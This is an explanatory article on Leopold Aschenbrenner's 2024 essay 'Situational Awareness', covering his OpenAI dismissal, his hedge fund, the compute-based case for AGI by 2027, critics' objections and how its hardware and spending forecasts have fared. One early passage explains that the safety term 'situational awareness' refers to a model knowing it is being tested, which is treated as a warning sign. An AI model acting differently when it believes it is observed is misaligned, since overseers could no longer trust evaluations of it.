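# AGI timeline essays as forecasts, investment theses and calls for a national AI race

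## The essay, its author and the fund that followed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do cognitive work at or above human level. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across most kinds of thinking. Experts disagree by decades about when either will arrive, and a few people have written long essays and scenarios arguing for an early date. One of the most widely read is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher then in his early twenties. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", predicted a US government project to build it, and argued that the United States must stay ahead of China. He also started a hedge fund, a private and lightly regulated investment fund, under the same name. It grew to more than $20 billion in assets by the middle of 2026, according to Barchart's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's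 Situational Awareness Surpasses $20 Billion*, and nearly collapsed that July, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*.

The essay grew out of AI safety circles, made up of researchers, funders and online forums concerned with catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Many people in these circles have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. The title also comes from these circles, where "situational awareness" means a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, for instance that it is being tested, and counts as a warning sign. Aschenbrenner used the phrase for the "few hundred" people who, in his view, understood in 2024 how fast AI was moving.

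The essay's ideas were newer to some readers than to others. A specialist in AI governance told Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, that Aschenbrenner had taken "common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. In June 2024, Axios reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* that his was a minority view in the industry and that most experts did not expect AGI to develop out of language models. These descriptions can both be right, because a belief can be common in a few San Francisco labs and rare everywhere else. An essay can spread such a belief from insiders to officials and investors.

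Aschenbrenner was born in Germany to two doctors. He entered Columbia University at 15, co-founded its effective altruism chapter and graduated first in his class at 19. In 2022 he joined the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, which collapsed that November along with Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The next year he moved to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems far smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. Goldman also reports Aschenbrenner's account, in which the leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shown to three outside researchers for comment, which he said was normal practice at the time. He said the real cause was an earlier memo, in which he had called OpenAI's protection against foreign theft of its models and algorithms "egregiously insufficient".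 OpenAI replied that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and disputed much of what he had said about the matter. Within weeks of his dismissal, the team's two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, also left, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

### The five parts of the essay

Part I, "From GPT-4 to AGI", contains the forecast that made the essay famous. Aschenbrenner extends past trends in computing power and algorithms, and adds the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can work on their own. He likens GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to a preschooler and GPT-4, its 2023 model, to a smart high-school student, and he expects another jump of that size by the end of 2027. His working test for AGI is whether a model can do the job of an AI researcher or engineer.

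That choice of test matters for Part II, "From AGI to Superintelligence", because if models can do AI research, a laboratory can run many of them on it. Aschenbrenner imagines hundreds of millions of automated researchers making a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. AI would then advance quickly from human level to vastly superhuman, and he expects superintelligence by the end of the decade.

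Part III, "The Challenges", is by far the longest at 67 pages and covers four problems. The first is the industrial buildup, which would require many trillions of dollars for chips, data centres and power plants, and growth of tens of percent in American electricity production. The second is espionage, since he thought the laboratories were handing their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. The third, which he had worked on at OpenAI, is how to reliably control AI much smarter than its makers. He calls this unsolved but solvable, with a serious danger of failure if progress becomes very fast. In the last chapter, on China, he argues that superintelligence would give whoever holds it a decisive military and economic advantage, so the "free world" has to keep its lead.

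In Part IV, "The Project", he predicts that the US government will start taking all this seriously and that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028. He writes that no startup can handle superintelligence. In Part V, "Parting Thoughts", which is only a few pages long, he asks what follows if he and the people who think like him are right. His answer is mostly about responsibility. He writes that no "crack team" is coming to deal with the problem, a line that Axios included among its ten takeaways.

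Aschenbrenner writes most of the series in the future tense, more often saying that something *will* happen than that someone *should* do it, so his recommendations are easy to miss. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reflects this ambiguity when it says that he "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project, a reference to the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

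### When the fund began

Accounts of the fund's origin differ, and the order of events has some importance because an author with a financial stake in his thesis has a reason to oversell it. The earliest date on record is 6 May 2024, when the legal entity was formed in Delaware, according to *Situational Awareness LP* (2026), a reconstruction of the firm's history from public documents. This was a few weeks after the dismissal and about a month before the essay. However, registration does not mean the fund was already operating, and the entity changed its legal form in October.

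On 4 June, the Dwarkesh Podcast released *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), a four-and-a-half-hour interview. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, said in the opening minutes that Aschenbrenner was releasing the essay series that day and launching an investment firm. According to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*, Aschenbrenner told Patel that the firm would have far more situational awareness than the people who manage money in New York. Later that month, Axios described him as the founder of an AGI investment firm and "not a disinterested party".

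But the firm's own website, Situational Awareness, gives September 2024 as the founding date. On 23 September the main fund filed its first Form D, the notice that tells the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that a private fund is offering interests to investors. It had not yet sold any. In a later version of the notice, the fund, Situational Awareness Partners LP (2025), gave 1 November 2024 as the date of its first sale and $5 million as the minimum investment.

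The firm is about a month older than the essay, and the fund's first sale came five months after the essay was published. Aschenbrenner therefore had no such fund through which to profit from any jump in share prices that the essay might have caused in the summer of 2024. But when he published it, he already had backers for an investment firm built on its thesis, and he did not hide this. Goldman reports that some former colleagues suspected he had laid the groundwork while still at OpenAI. The May registration does not show whether he had made plans before then.

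Aschenbrenner names four anchor investors on the essay's website. Patrick and John Collison are brothers who founded the payments company Stripe. Nat Friedman used to run GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, and Daniel Gross was his investing partner. Both later went to work on AI at Meta. The investors knew Aschenbrenner's writing. Friedman reportedly got in touch after reading one of his blog posts in 2023, and Patrick Collison had met him at a dinner in 2021. Aschenbrenner hired Carl Shulman, whom he also thanks in the essay, as director of research. Shulman is an AI forecaster with long-standing ties to AI safety circles and some hedge-fund experience. By March 2026 he owned between a quarter and a half of the management firm, according to the filings in *Situational Awareness LP*.

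The usual figure for the starting capital is about $225 million, but the evidence for it is thin. The main source is Syz Group's *The 25-year-old who bet on AI's infrastructure*, a post on a bank's blog that does not break the sum down by backer. Barchart, summarising reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, gives "a few hundred million dollars". The firm's first 13F filing, the quarterly disclosure that large managers make of their listed US holdings, listed $254.8 million of shares in six companies at the end of 2024. That is consistent with a start of roughly $225 million but does not confirm it, because a 13F leaves out cash, private investments and bets on falling prices.

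### Forecast, advocacy and market signal

Readers have treated the essay as a prediction, as lobbying and as an investment pitch. Each reading implies a different standard of success, and evidence that supports one may do little to support another.

A forecast states an outcome, a date and a degree of confidence, so anyone can score it once the date has passed. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives AGI by the end of 2027 a probability of 80% will score 0.04 if it arrives by then and 0.64 if it does not, while someone who gives it 30% will score 0.49 or 0.09. Either of them might call the event "strikingly plausible", as Aschenbrenner does. His headline claim has a date but no probability, so readers can only judge it more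 loosely.

The target is firmer, because people can observe whether a machine does the work of an AI engineer, but it is not entirely firm. In the same chapter, Aschenbrenner also writes of models "as smart as PhDs or experts" and of replacements for remote workers in general, which is much broader. Such differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. They cite a survey of AI researchers with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The survey's median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to use the machines, was 2116.

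The essay contains more to check than its headline forecast. Aschenbrenner wrote that machines would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and that the United States would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Test results and products can show whether machines have overtaken graduates. The leak is harder to check, because it could have happened on schedule without ever becoming public. These smaller claims matter more because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field has no set of resolved AGI forecasts from which to learn whose confidence deserves trust.

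Advocacy recommends an action, and it succeeds if people take that action, whether or not the prediction behind it comes true. A forecast alone does not dictate what to do. Sarma and colleagues note that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may still disagree about how to act because they weigh risks and benefits differently. Goldman compares the essay's purpose to that of the "Long Telegram", in which the American diplomat George Kennan tried to alert Washington to the Soviet threat. She also quotes Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI. He felt on reading the essay that "some general or national security person" would conclude that it required action. If the essay had this effect, there should be evidence in executive orders, budgets and new programmes, and in officials who cite it or say that it changed their minds. Such statements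 from officials are scarcer but stronger evidence, since a government that already wanted to outrun China might have taken the same measures without the essay.

A market signal is information for investors that changes prices or flows of money. Aschenbrenner had investors in mind from the start. He opened his blog announcement with "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI", meaning that share prices did not yet reflect it. Evidence of a signal would be a change in prices or flows of money after the essay appeared or the fund disclosed its holdings, with some reason to think that one caused the other. The fund's own profits are weaker evidence, because its holdings could have risen even if no other investor had heard of the essay. The fund took its first money in November, so it could profit from a thesis published in June only to the extent that the market had not already accepted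 it by then.

An essay can be a forecast, an investment thesis and a call for a national AI race at once, but these roles interfere with one another. If the US government started an AGI project in 2027 because officials had read Part IV, the prediction would have come true and the advocacy would have worked, but Aschenbrenner would deserve less credit for foresight because he had helped cause what he predicted. The fund mixes the roles further. Hedgeweek reports that he described it as a combination of investment firm and AI-focused intellectual hub. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, told Goldman that the fund was a "theory of change" in which Aschenbrenner would earn a hearing in the financial world by putting his own money behind the forecast. A spokesperson for the fund said that Aschenbrenner had almost all of his net worth in it.

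## How the essay derives AGI by 2027

The advocacy and the investment thesis both depend on the forecast in Part I. Aschenbrenner writes that accepting it requires believing only in "straight lines on a graph", not in science fiction. One line tracks the computing power laboratories use to train their largest models, and another tracks how efficiently they use it. When he wrote, both had risen fairly steadily for about a decade, and models had become more capable over the same period.

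### Why he trusts the trend lines

His best evidence concerns MATH, a set of hard problems from high-school mathematics competitions. When its creators released it in 2021, GPT-3 could solve about 5% of the problems, and they wrote that simply making models bigger would be an impractical way to solve the rest. That August, professional forecasters predicted the best score for June 2022. The actual score was about 50%, above their predicted range, and the typical machine-learning researcher had been even more pessimistic. By 2024 the best models scored over 90%. He also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who bet in January 2023 that no AI would earn an A on his midterm exams by 2029, about two months before GPT-4 earned one.

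Sceptics in those years did tend to underestimate progress, as one would expect if they were underrating a steady trend. Sarma and colleagues, who review the same forecasting experiment, report that AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records on short-range questions) both made this error. The machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters kept guessing too low.

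But Aschenbrenner chose his examples, and in nearly all of them sceptics were wrong. A fair assessment would include times when people who trusted the trend expected too much. Sarma and colleagues point out that skill at predicting next year's test results may not carry over to predicting general intelligence.

### Counting orders of magnitude

The essay measures gains in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a tenfold change. Combined gains add in OOMs, so a tenfold gain in computing power and a tenfold gain in efficiency make two OOMs, or a hundredfold gain. Half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2.

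The first line is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Using estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, Aschenbrenner puts growth at about half an OOM a year over the previous 15 years. Compute grew faster than chips ever improved because companies were also buying far more of them. His figure is somewhat cautious, since Sarma and colleagues give growth of four to six times a year since 2010, or 0.6 to 0.8 OOM.

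The second line is algorithmic efficiency. A training method that reaches the same performance with half the calculation has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Aschenbrenner multiplies compute by these gains to get what he calls "effective compute". On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, the calculation needed for a given score fell by about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with more uncertainty. The leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods, so for recent years he relies partly on prices. OpenAI charged about the same for GPT-4 at its release as it had for GPT-3, a much weaker model. He acknowledges that this evidence is indirect, because prices also fall when companies find cheaper ways to run a finished model.

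Two gains of half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year add up to one OOM a year, or a factor of 10,000 over four years. The essay, however, projects another increase of about 100,000 times by the end of 2027. The ranges in its estimates explain most of the difference.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 "very likely", 3 "plausible" |
| Algorithms | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3, best guess 2 |
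| Total effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling, counted separately | from raw model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

Two OOMs of compute and two of algorithmic progress add up to four, but the essay's central estimate is five. Reaching five requires either a third OOM of compute, which would take a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, or more algorithmic progress than the essay's best guess. The central estimate therefore depends on an optimistic figure for either compute or algorithms.

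His estimate is partly defensible because his projections for clusters start from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, rather than from its release in March 2023. From August 2022 to the end of 2027 is more than five years, which at one OOM a year gives slightly more than five OOMs. The faster growth in compute that Sarma and colleagues report would also help, bringing the four-year total to between 4.4 and 5.1 OOMs if algorithms contributed two.

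The fifth OOM matters because Aschenbrenner predicts a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which took at least 4.5 OOMs. Four would fall a little short, and three, the bottom of his range, well short. With five, a leading laboratory could train a GPT-4-level model in about a minute, if the original took three months.

### Unhobbling

These figures exclude unhobbling, his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. A model that must answer a mathematics problem immediately will often fail, but it may succeed if it can work through the steps first. He estimates that this change can be equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on reasoning problems. Tools and surrounding software help too. On SWE-bench, a test made from real programming tasks, GPT-4 solved about 2% of the tasks by itself and 14% to 23% inside Devin, an early coding agent.

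He expects three further changes to turn the chatbot into something like a colleague. The model would take in a company's documents and conversations as a new employee does, use a computer as a person does, and think for much longer. He equates a minute of human thinking with about 100 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Models in 2024 could think coherently for hundreds of tokens, equivalent to a few minutes, while millions of tokens would be equivalent to months of work. In an experiment with the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs of extra thinking could replace about one OOM of training. If language models behaved similarly, four OOMs of extra thinking would be worth about three OOMs of training, though one board game is weak evidence for that.

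Aschenbrenner believes that unhobbling matters about as much as the other two sources of progress, but he finds it hard to put on the same scale. His main graph shows only base models, the raw products of initial training, and a note beside it says that unhobbling is left out. Some reviewers have nevertheless counted it as a further half OOM a year, which would turn 10,000 times into a million over four years. Unhobbling makes the forecast harder to check because it has no agreed measure, whereas outsiders can estimate how much computing a laboratory used and how efficiently it used it. A generous guess about unhobbling could therefore make up for a shortfall in the other two.

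### From automated research to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner uses prices to estimate how many automated researchers could run on the available chips. He assumes tens of millions of chips in 2027, each equivalent to Nvidia's A100 and costing about $1 an hour. At OpenAI's 2024 prices, a dollar bought some 33,000 tokens, so 30 million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute produces 6,000 an hour, so the chips would match roughly 170 million people, which he rounds to 200 million. Reserving half of the chips for experiments leaves 100 million automated researchers, compared with a few hundred human researchers at a leading laboratory in 2024.

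His argument requires only that a million times more labour speed up progress tenfold, not a millionfold. At half an OOM a year, people would take a decade to improve algorithms by five OOMs. At ten times that speed, the same work would take a year. Five OOMs is about the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He gets from AGI to superintelligence in about a year by adding another jump of that size to a system that can already replace its makers.

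The most important obstacle, in his view, is that the automated researchers would have no more chips for their experiments than the people they replaced. He answers that the automated researchers would waste much less computing. Colleagues told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. The automated researchers could also test ideas on small models, which by then would be the size of GPT-4.

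Aschenbrenner credits the best counterargument to his friend James Bradbury. Universities employ tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers, yet they contribute little to the most advanced models, which Bradbury attributed to a lack of computing power. If so, adding researchers without adding chips would achieve little. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics were working on other problems and did not know the laboratories' methods. That may well be true, but it shows only that academia is a poor test of whether more researchers would help without more chips.

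Ideas may also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The essay responds with a rough calculation. Over four years, algorithms had become 100 times more efficient, while the research staff at a leading laboratory had grown perhaps tenfold. If the next hundredfold gain again requires ten times the effort, and the previous gain makes it possible to run 100 times as many automated researchers, progress will sustain itself.

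A weakness of this calculation is that he credits all the progress to people, although some of it must have come from extra chips. On his own trend line, training compute also grew about a hundredfold in those four years, and researchers presumably had far more compute for their experiments. In an explosion lasting a year, the number of chips could not grow at anything like the same rate as the number of automated researchers. He also argues, without relying on this calculation, that a one-time, million-fold increase in effort would bring large gains even if they later petered out, but the size of those gains depends on the same unknown.

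Sarma and colleagues treat this as one of the main open disputes in the field. Some researchers think superintelligence could arrive a decade or more after AI fully automates research, while others expect it within months. Greater automation might also be needed just to keep progress at its present pace, a possibility Aschenbrenner dismisses as an unlikely coincidence.

He also gives a slower timetable. In 2026–27, an almost complete automated engineer speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2. In 2027–28, models do more than 90% of a researcher's work and the factor passes three. In 2028–29, it reaches ten, and superintelligence follows. If AGI means a system that can fully do an AI researcher's job, this timetable puts it in about 2028 rather than by 2027.

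### The clusters and the money

The compute forecast assumes that new data centers and power stations will be built. The table gives Aschenbrenner's projection for the largest single training cluster. He calls the figures rough. He counts the full cost of building a cluster, so he puts GPT-4's at about $500 million rather than the $100 million people often cite.

| Year | Compute relative to GPT-4's cluster | Chips (in Nvidia H100s) | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
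|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 10 times | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 100 times | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam |
| 2028 | 1,000 times | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 10,000 times | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity |

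Most AI chips run finished models for customers, so he makes a second projection for the whole world. It assumes spending doubles every year, slower than the roughly threefold annual growth of the largest clusters. TSMC, in the last column, is the Taiwanese company that manufactures the most advanced chips.

| Year | World AI investment | AI chips shipped (in H100s) | Power, as share of US electricity | Share of TSMC's 2024 advanced capacity |
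|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | hundreds of millions | 100% | 4 times |

He argues that investors would pay for this as long as each round of spending earned enough to justify the next. OpenAI's annualized revenue had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. Extending that pace, he projects that one large technology company will earn $100 billion a year from AI by about the middle of 2026. Investment of $1 trillion a year would be around 3% of American GDP. Between 1841 and 1850, British railway investors spent a total of about 40% of one year's GDP. Such precedents show that a country can spend on this scale, but not that AI will earn enough to attract the investment.

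### Energy and data

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's objections concern energy and data. Extending the lines on the graph assumes there will be enough of both. The single cluster in the last row of the first table would need as much power as a hundred large nuclear reactors produce, in a country whose electricity generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade.

Aschenbrenner proposes powering the clusters with natural gas. He estimates that the gas already produced from the Marcellus and Utica shale, around Pennsylvania, could generate 150 GW in simple generators or 250 GW in more efficient plants. For a 100 GW cluster, he proposes $100 billion of power plants and about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months. But at the output he assumes for each well, 100 GW would take between 1,400 and 2,400 wells, depending on the type of plant. Drilling them would take up to 20 months,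 so the plan would still be feasible. He concedes that building enough turbines would be harder than finding the gas, and he blames permits and climate commitments for much of the expected delay.

The last row matters little to the forecast of AGI by 2027. He thinks a cluster costing $100 billion or less will probably be enough for AGI, which falls between the rows for 2026 and 2028. Supplying up to 10 GW in one place, about as much as Washington state uses, would still be difficult, but laboratories could ease the problem by spreading a training run over several sites. Energy is therefore a stronger objection to a trillion-dollar cluster by 2030 than to the headline forecast.

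The data objection applies sooner. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, and one large public copy of the internet holds about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. Models can train on the same text several times, but one study found that the benefit almost disappears after 16 passes. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that training will exhaust the supply of good, human-written public text between 2026 and 2032. Without a new source of data, more computing would then bring much smaller gains.

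Aschenbrenner acknowledges "a very real chance things stall out", but he hopes that models can learn more from each page. A student reading a mathematics textbook stops to think, attempts the exercises, fails and tries again, while a language model in training skims the book once. He points to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, which first imitated human games and then improved by playing millions of games against itself.

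*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), published in the legal and security publication Lawfare, replied in detail to this and other parts of the forecast. Kannegieter objected that Go always has a winner, whereas most real tasks have no such clear measure of success. A talk that Aschenbrenner cites when discussing AlphaGo makes the same point. Kannegieter added that experts have never written down much of what they know, and that computer-generated text is useful only if it resembles the world.

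Later results have weakened part of this objection. Training by trial and error works well where a computer can check the answer. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to raise a model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71%, without human examples of how to reason. AI research only partly meets this condition. A model can learn from an experiment's numerical result, but it may take years to find out whether the question was worth asking.

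### From effective compute to a researcher's job

The forecast's weakest step is the assumption that the five OOMs, even if they arrive on time, will produce an AI that can do a researcher's work. A model's accuracy at predicting the next piece of text is what improves most regularly with compute, and Sarma and colleagues consider it unclear how such measures relate to general intelligence. They place Aschenbrenner among the "scaling maximalists", who expect larger versions of current systems, with modest improvements, to be enough for AGI.

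Aschenbrenner replies that practical skills also improve smoothly. OpenAI found that GPT-4's performance on coding problems fit a regular curve across six orders of magnitude of compute, and he thinks similar trends usually appear once someone finds the right graph. But a forecaster needs that graph in advance. In 2024 Aschenbrenner had no graph that extended to the work of an AI researcher, so he relied on his comparison of models with schoolchildren.

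He places GPT-3 between the preschooler and the high-school student, as an elementary-school pupil. He calculates that, on this scale, AI has matured about three times as fast as a child. Another four years at that rate would add 12 years to a 17-year-old, giving 29, a plausible age for a researcher with a doctorate. But the scale has only three points, which he chose by judging what impressed people about each model, and equal increases in compute may not produce equal increases in age. He admits that the comparison is "difficult and flawed".

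Kannegieter attacked the essay's starting point. In 2024, high-school students could drive cars and do long arithmetic, and lawyers could trust them not to invent court cases. None of this was true of GPT-4, though it could write a shopping list in iambic pentameter. A model that outperforms most students in an exam may therefore still lack half of what a job requires. Sarma and colleagues describe a later framework that supports this argument. It measures models against the versatility of a well-educated adult, using psychologists' categories of human ability. GPT-4 scored 27% and its 2025 successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with serious gaps in areas such as long-term memory.

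The best reply is that the working test covers only one job, AI research. That work is done entirely on computers, and the people who build the models know it well and have strong reasons to automate it first. A model could pass the test and still drive badly. This reply makes the claim much narrower, so the broader claim about replacing remote workers needs a separate argument.

Kannegieter's strongest claim was that language models cannot reason at all. He cited GPT-4's accuracy of under 10% at arithmetic with five-digit numbers, and a best score of 43% on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which people averaged 84%. These results are now out of date. Sarma and colleagues report that by February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored about 85% on a harder successor to ARC. People who treated such puzzles as a lasting barrier in 2024 made the mistake Aschenbrenner had warned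 about.

Hallucinations, false statements that models present as fact, were a better objection. Kannegieter noted that Aschenbrenner uses the word once in 165 pages. An automated researcher builds each step on the last, so small errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Aschenbrenner expected models to learn to check and correct their own work, in which case this calculation would no longer apply.

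METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has since provided something closer to the graph that he lacked. It measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human professional would need. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached nearly five hours by the end of 2025. Errors did not stop models from doing longer work. However, a 50% success rate is far below what most employers would accept, and the tasks have a clear goal, which research often lacks.

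### From "strikingly plausible" to a probability

Aschenbrenner's confidence varies across the series. At the start of Part I he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and by the end of that part he says "we are on course" for it, though he immediately adds that the error bars are large. At the end of the series he describes the whole story as the single most likely scenario for the decade, but the most likely of many scenarios can still be improbable. For example, someone might give 2028 a 15% chance of being the year of AGI, more than any other year, and still expect AGI to come after 2030.

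Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, so he argues that people should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude of compute instead of over years. He expects the world to pass through about ten orders of magnitude this decade, as spending, specialised chips and research staff all grow quickly. That growth cannot last, so he expects progress to slow sharply after the early 2030s. He therefore thinks AGI is more likely to arrive before the slowdown than soon after it, and that if it does not come in the next five to ten years, it may be a long way off.

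The argument lacks an estimate of how many OOMs beyond GPT-4 AGI requires, which can't be read off the trend lines. Suppose a reader thinks AGI is equally likely to need any amount up to 20 OOMs. Gaining five OOMs by the end of 2027 would then give a 25% chance of reaching AGI. If the upper limit were ten OOMs, the chance would be 50%. Surveys are little help either. Kannegieter cites one in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that work like their own would be automated by around 2060, but Sarma and colleagues point out that the survey's median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023.

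Their review also lists what a good forecast should have: a clear definition, tests of how the result changes with the assumptions, independent checks, and milestones that people can score along the way. Aschenbrenner does well on milestones. He publishes his ranges and much of his arithmetic, with yearly figures for chips, power and money that later reviewers have compared with events. His definition is better than most if readers hold him to the working test. He never shows how the date would move if, say, AGI needed eight OOMs instead of five, although his own trend of one OOM a year implies a delay of about three years. The checks before publication came largely from friends, many of them in the same laboratories and social circles and so likely to share the same mistakes.

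Sarma and colleagues also rate the robustness of the kinds of evidence that forecasters use: high for trends in compute, moderate for the continuation of scaling laws, and low for predictions of a specific date. Aschenbrenner's argument uses all three in that order.

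## How the technical and industrial predictions have fared

Many of the smaller predictions can now be checked, although the predicted date for AGI has not passed. The predicted hardware and investment mostly arrived on time or early. Revenue came later than Aschenbrenner expected, but how much later depends on how his prediction is interpreted.

### Three reviews and their methods

In June 2025 a contributor to an online forum popular in safety circles published the first detailed audit. The auditor converted each trend into a figure for mid-2025 and compared it with company statements, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's data. Four American technology companies planned to spend about $320 billion that year, close to the $300 billion that the trend implied, though not all of it was for AI. The auditor also judged chips and power to be on trend. The largest training clusters were up to half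 an order of magnitude (OOM) smaller than the trend implied, and revenue was several months behind. Training compute for Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, was about 0.4 OOM above trend, while recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were 0.2 to 0.5 OOM below it.

Some of these grades were generous. The auditor's estimate that AI used close to 3% of American power supply included 7 to 9 GW that companies had contracted for but were not yet using. By the auditor's own figures, AI chips took up 6% to 7% of TSMC's advanced production, about half of what the trend implied, yet the auditor judged that chip supply had met its targets.

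The estimate for algorithms uses the wrong time span. The auditor combined published savings from better training methods, model designs and data into a gain of 3.5 to 10 times, and spread it over the "15 months since GPT-4", when GPT-4 was already 27 months old. Over 27 months, the same gain is 0.24 to 0.44 OOM a year, below the 0.5 OOM that Aschenbrenner assumed. The true figure could be higher, because laboratories keep their best methods secret, or lower, because, as one reader objected, they adopt few of the training methods for which researchers claim big savings.

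AI did most of the work on a second review, published on another forum in March 2026. The reviewer supplied the prompts and the framing, using Anthropic's chatbot Claude to check the essay's main claims against evidence from the web and Google's Gemini to criticise the result in two rounds. Covering 165 pages this way takes little effort, but readers quickly found problems. One pointed out that the review neglected competition with China, which is central to the essay, and the reviewer added a section on it. Another disputed a revenue figure for Anthropic.

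Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, rated most of the technical and industrial predictions as landed, supported or on track, but most of the political ones fell outside those categories. He relied on his own reading of the essay and the Patel interview, and set no numerical threshold for the ratings. He used evidence up to 21 May 2026 and updated the article in August. He attributes the difference to extrapolation, which he says works for regular processes, such as growth in computing, but fails for elections and alliances.

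### Clusters, spending and power

Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster of 2026 to draw about 1 GW. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the largest AI data centre then running, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had a capacity of 946 megawatts (MW). By November, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had overtaken it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and visible cooling equipment, and its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so New Carlisle could have anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW. These figures cover only the computing hardware. With cooling included, both sites would probably exceed 1 GW.

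The prediction held up even better for computing capacity. The essay predicted a cluster equivalent to a million H100 chips in 2026, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected 1.4 million for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still listed Colossus 2 as the largest site by this measure in November. Epoch AI also found that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is a factor of 3.3 a year, almost exactly the half an order of magnitude that Aschenbrenner predicted.

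But a data centre may have more computing power than any one training run can use, because Epoch AI groups buildings within about 10 km of one another, whether or not a network joins them, and companies also use these sites to serve customers. The 2025 auditor had looked for single training runs and found none on more than about 150,000 H100s, half of what the trend implied. Epoch AI now lists New Carlisle at 300,000 H100-equivalents in that same month, exactly on the trend. The sites have kept pace with the trend, but there is much less public evidence on training runs, and the forecast of AGI depends on how much computing goes into one model.

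Worldwide AI spending for 2026 is probably above the essay's forecast of $500 billion. Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total up to $740 billion. Some of that is not for AI, but if a little over two-thirds is, these four companies alone would meet the forecast. They may spend less than planned, however. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter to September after forecasting more than $50 billion. It is too early to judge the essay's forecast of over $1 trillion for 2027.

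Chip shipments rose with spending. Aschenbrenner expected shipments of tens of millions of H100-equivalents in 2026, and the auditor estimated 12 to 16 million chips for 2025. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of chips sold grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, the 2026 total would be at least 30 million.

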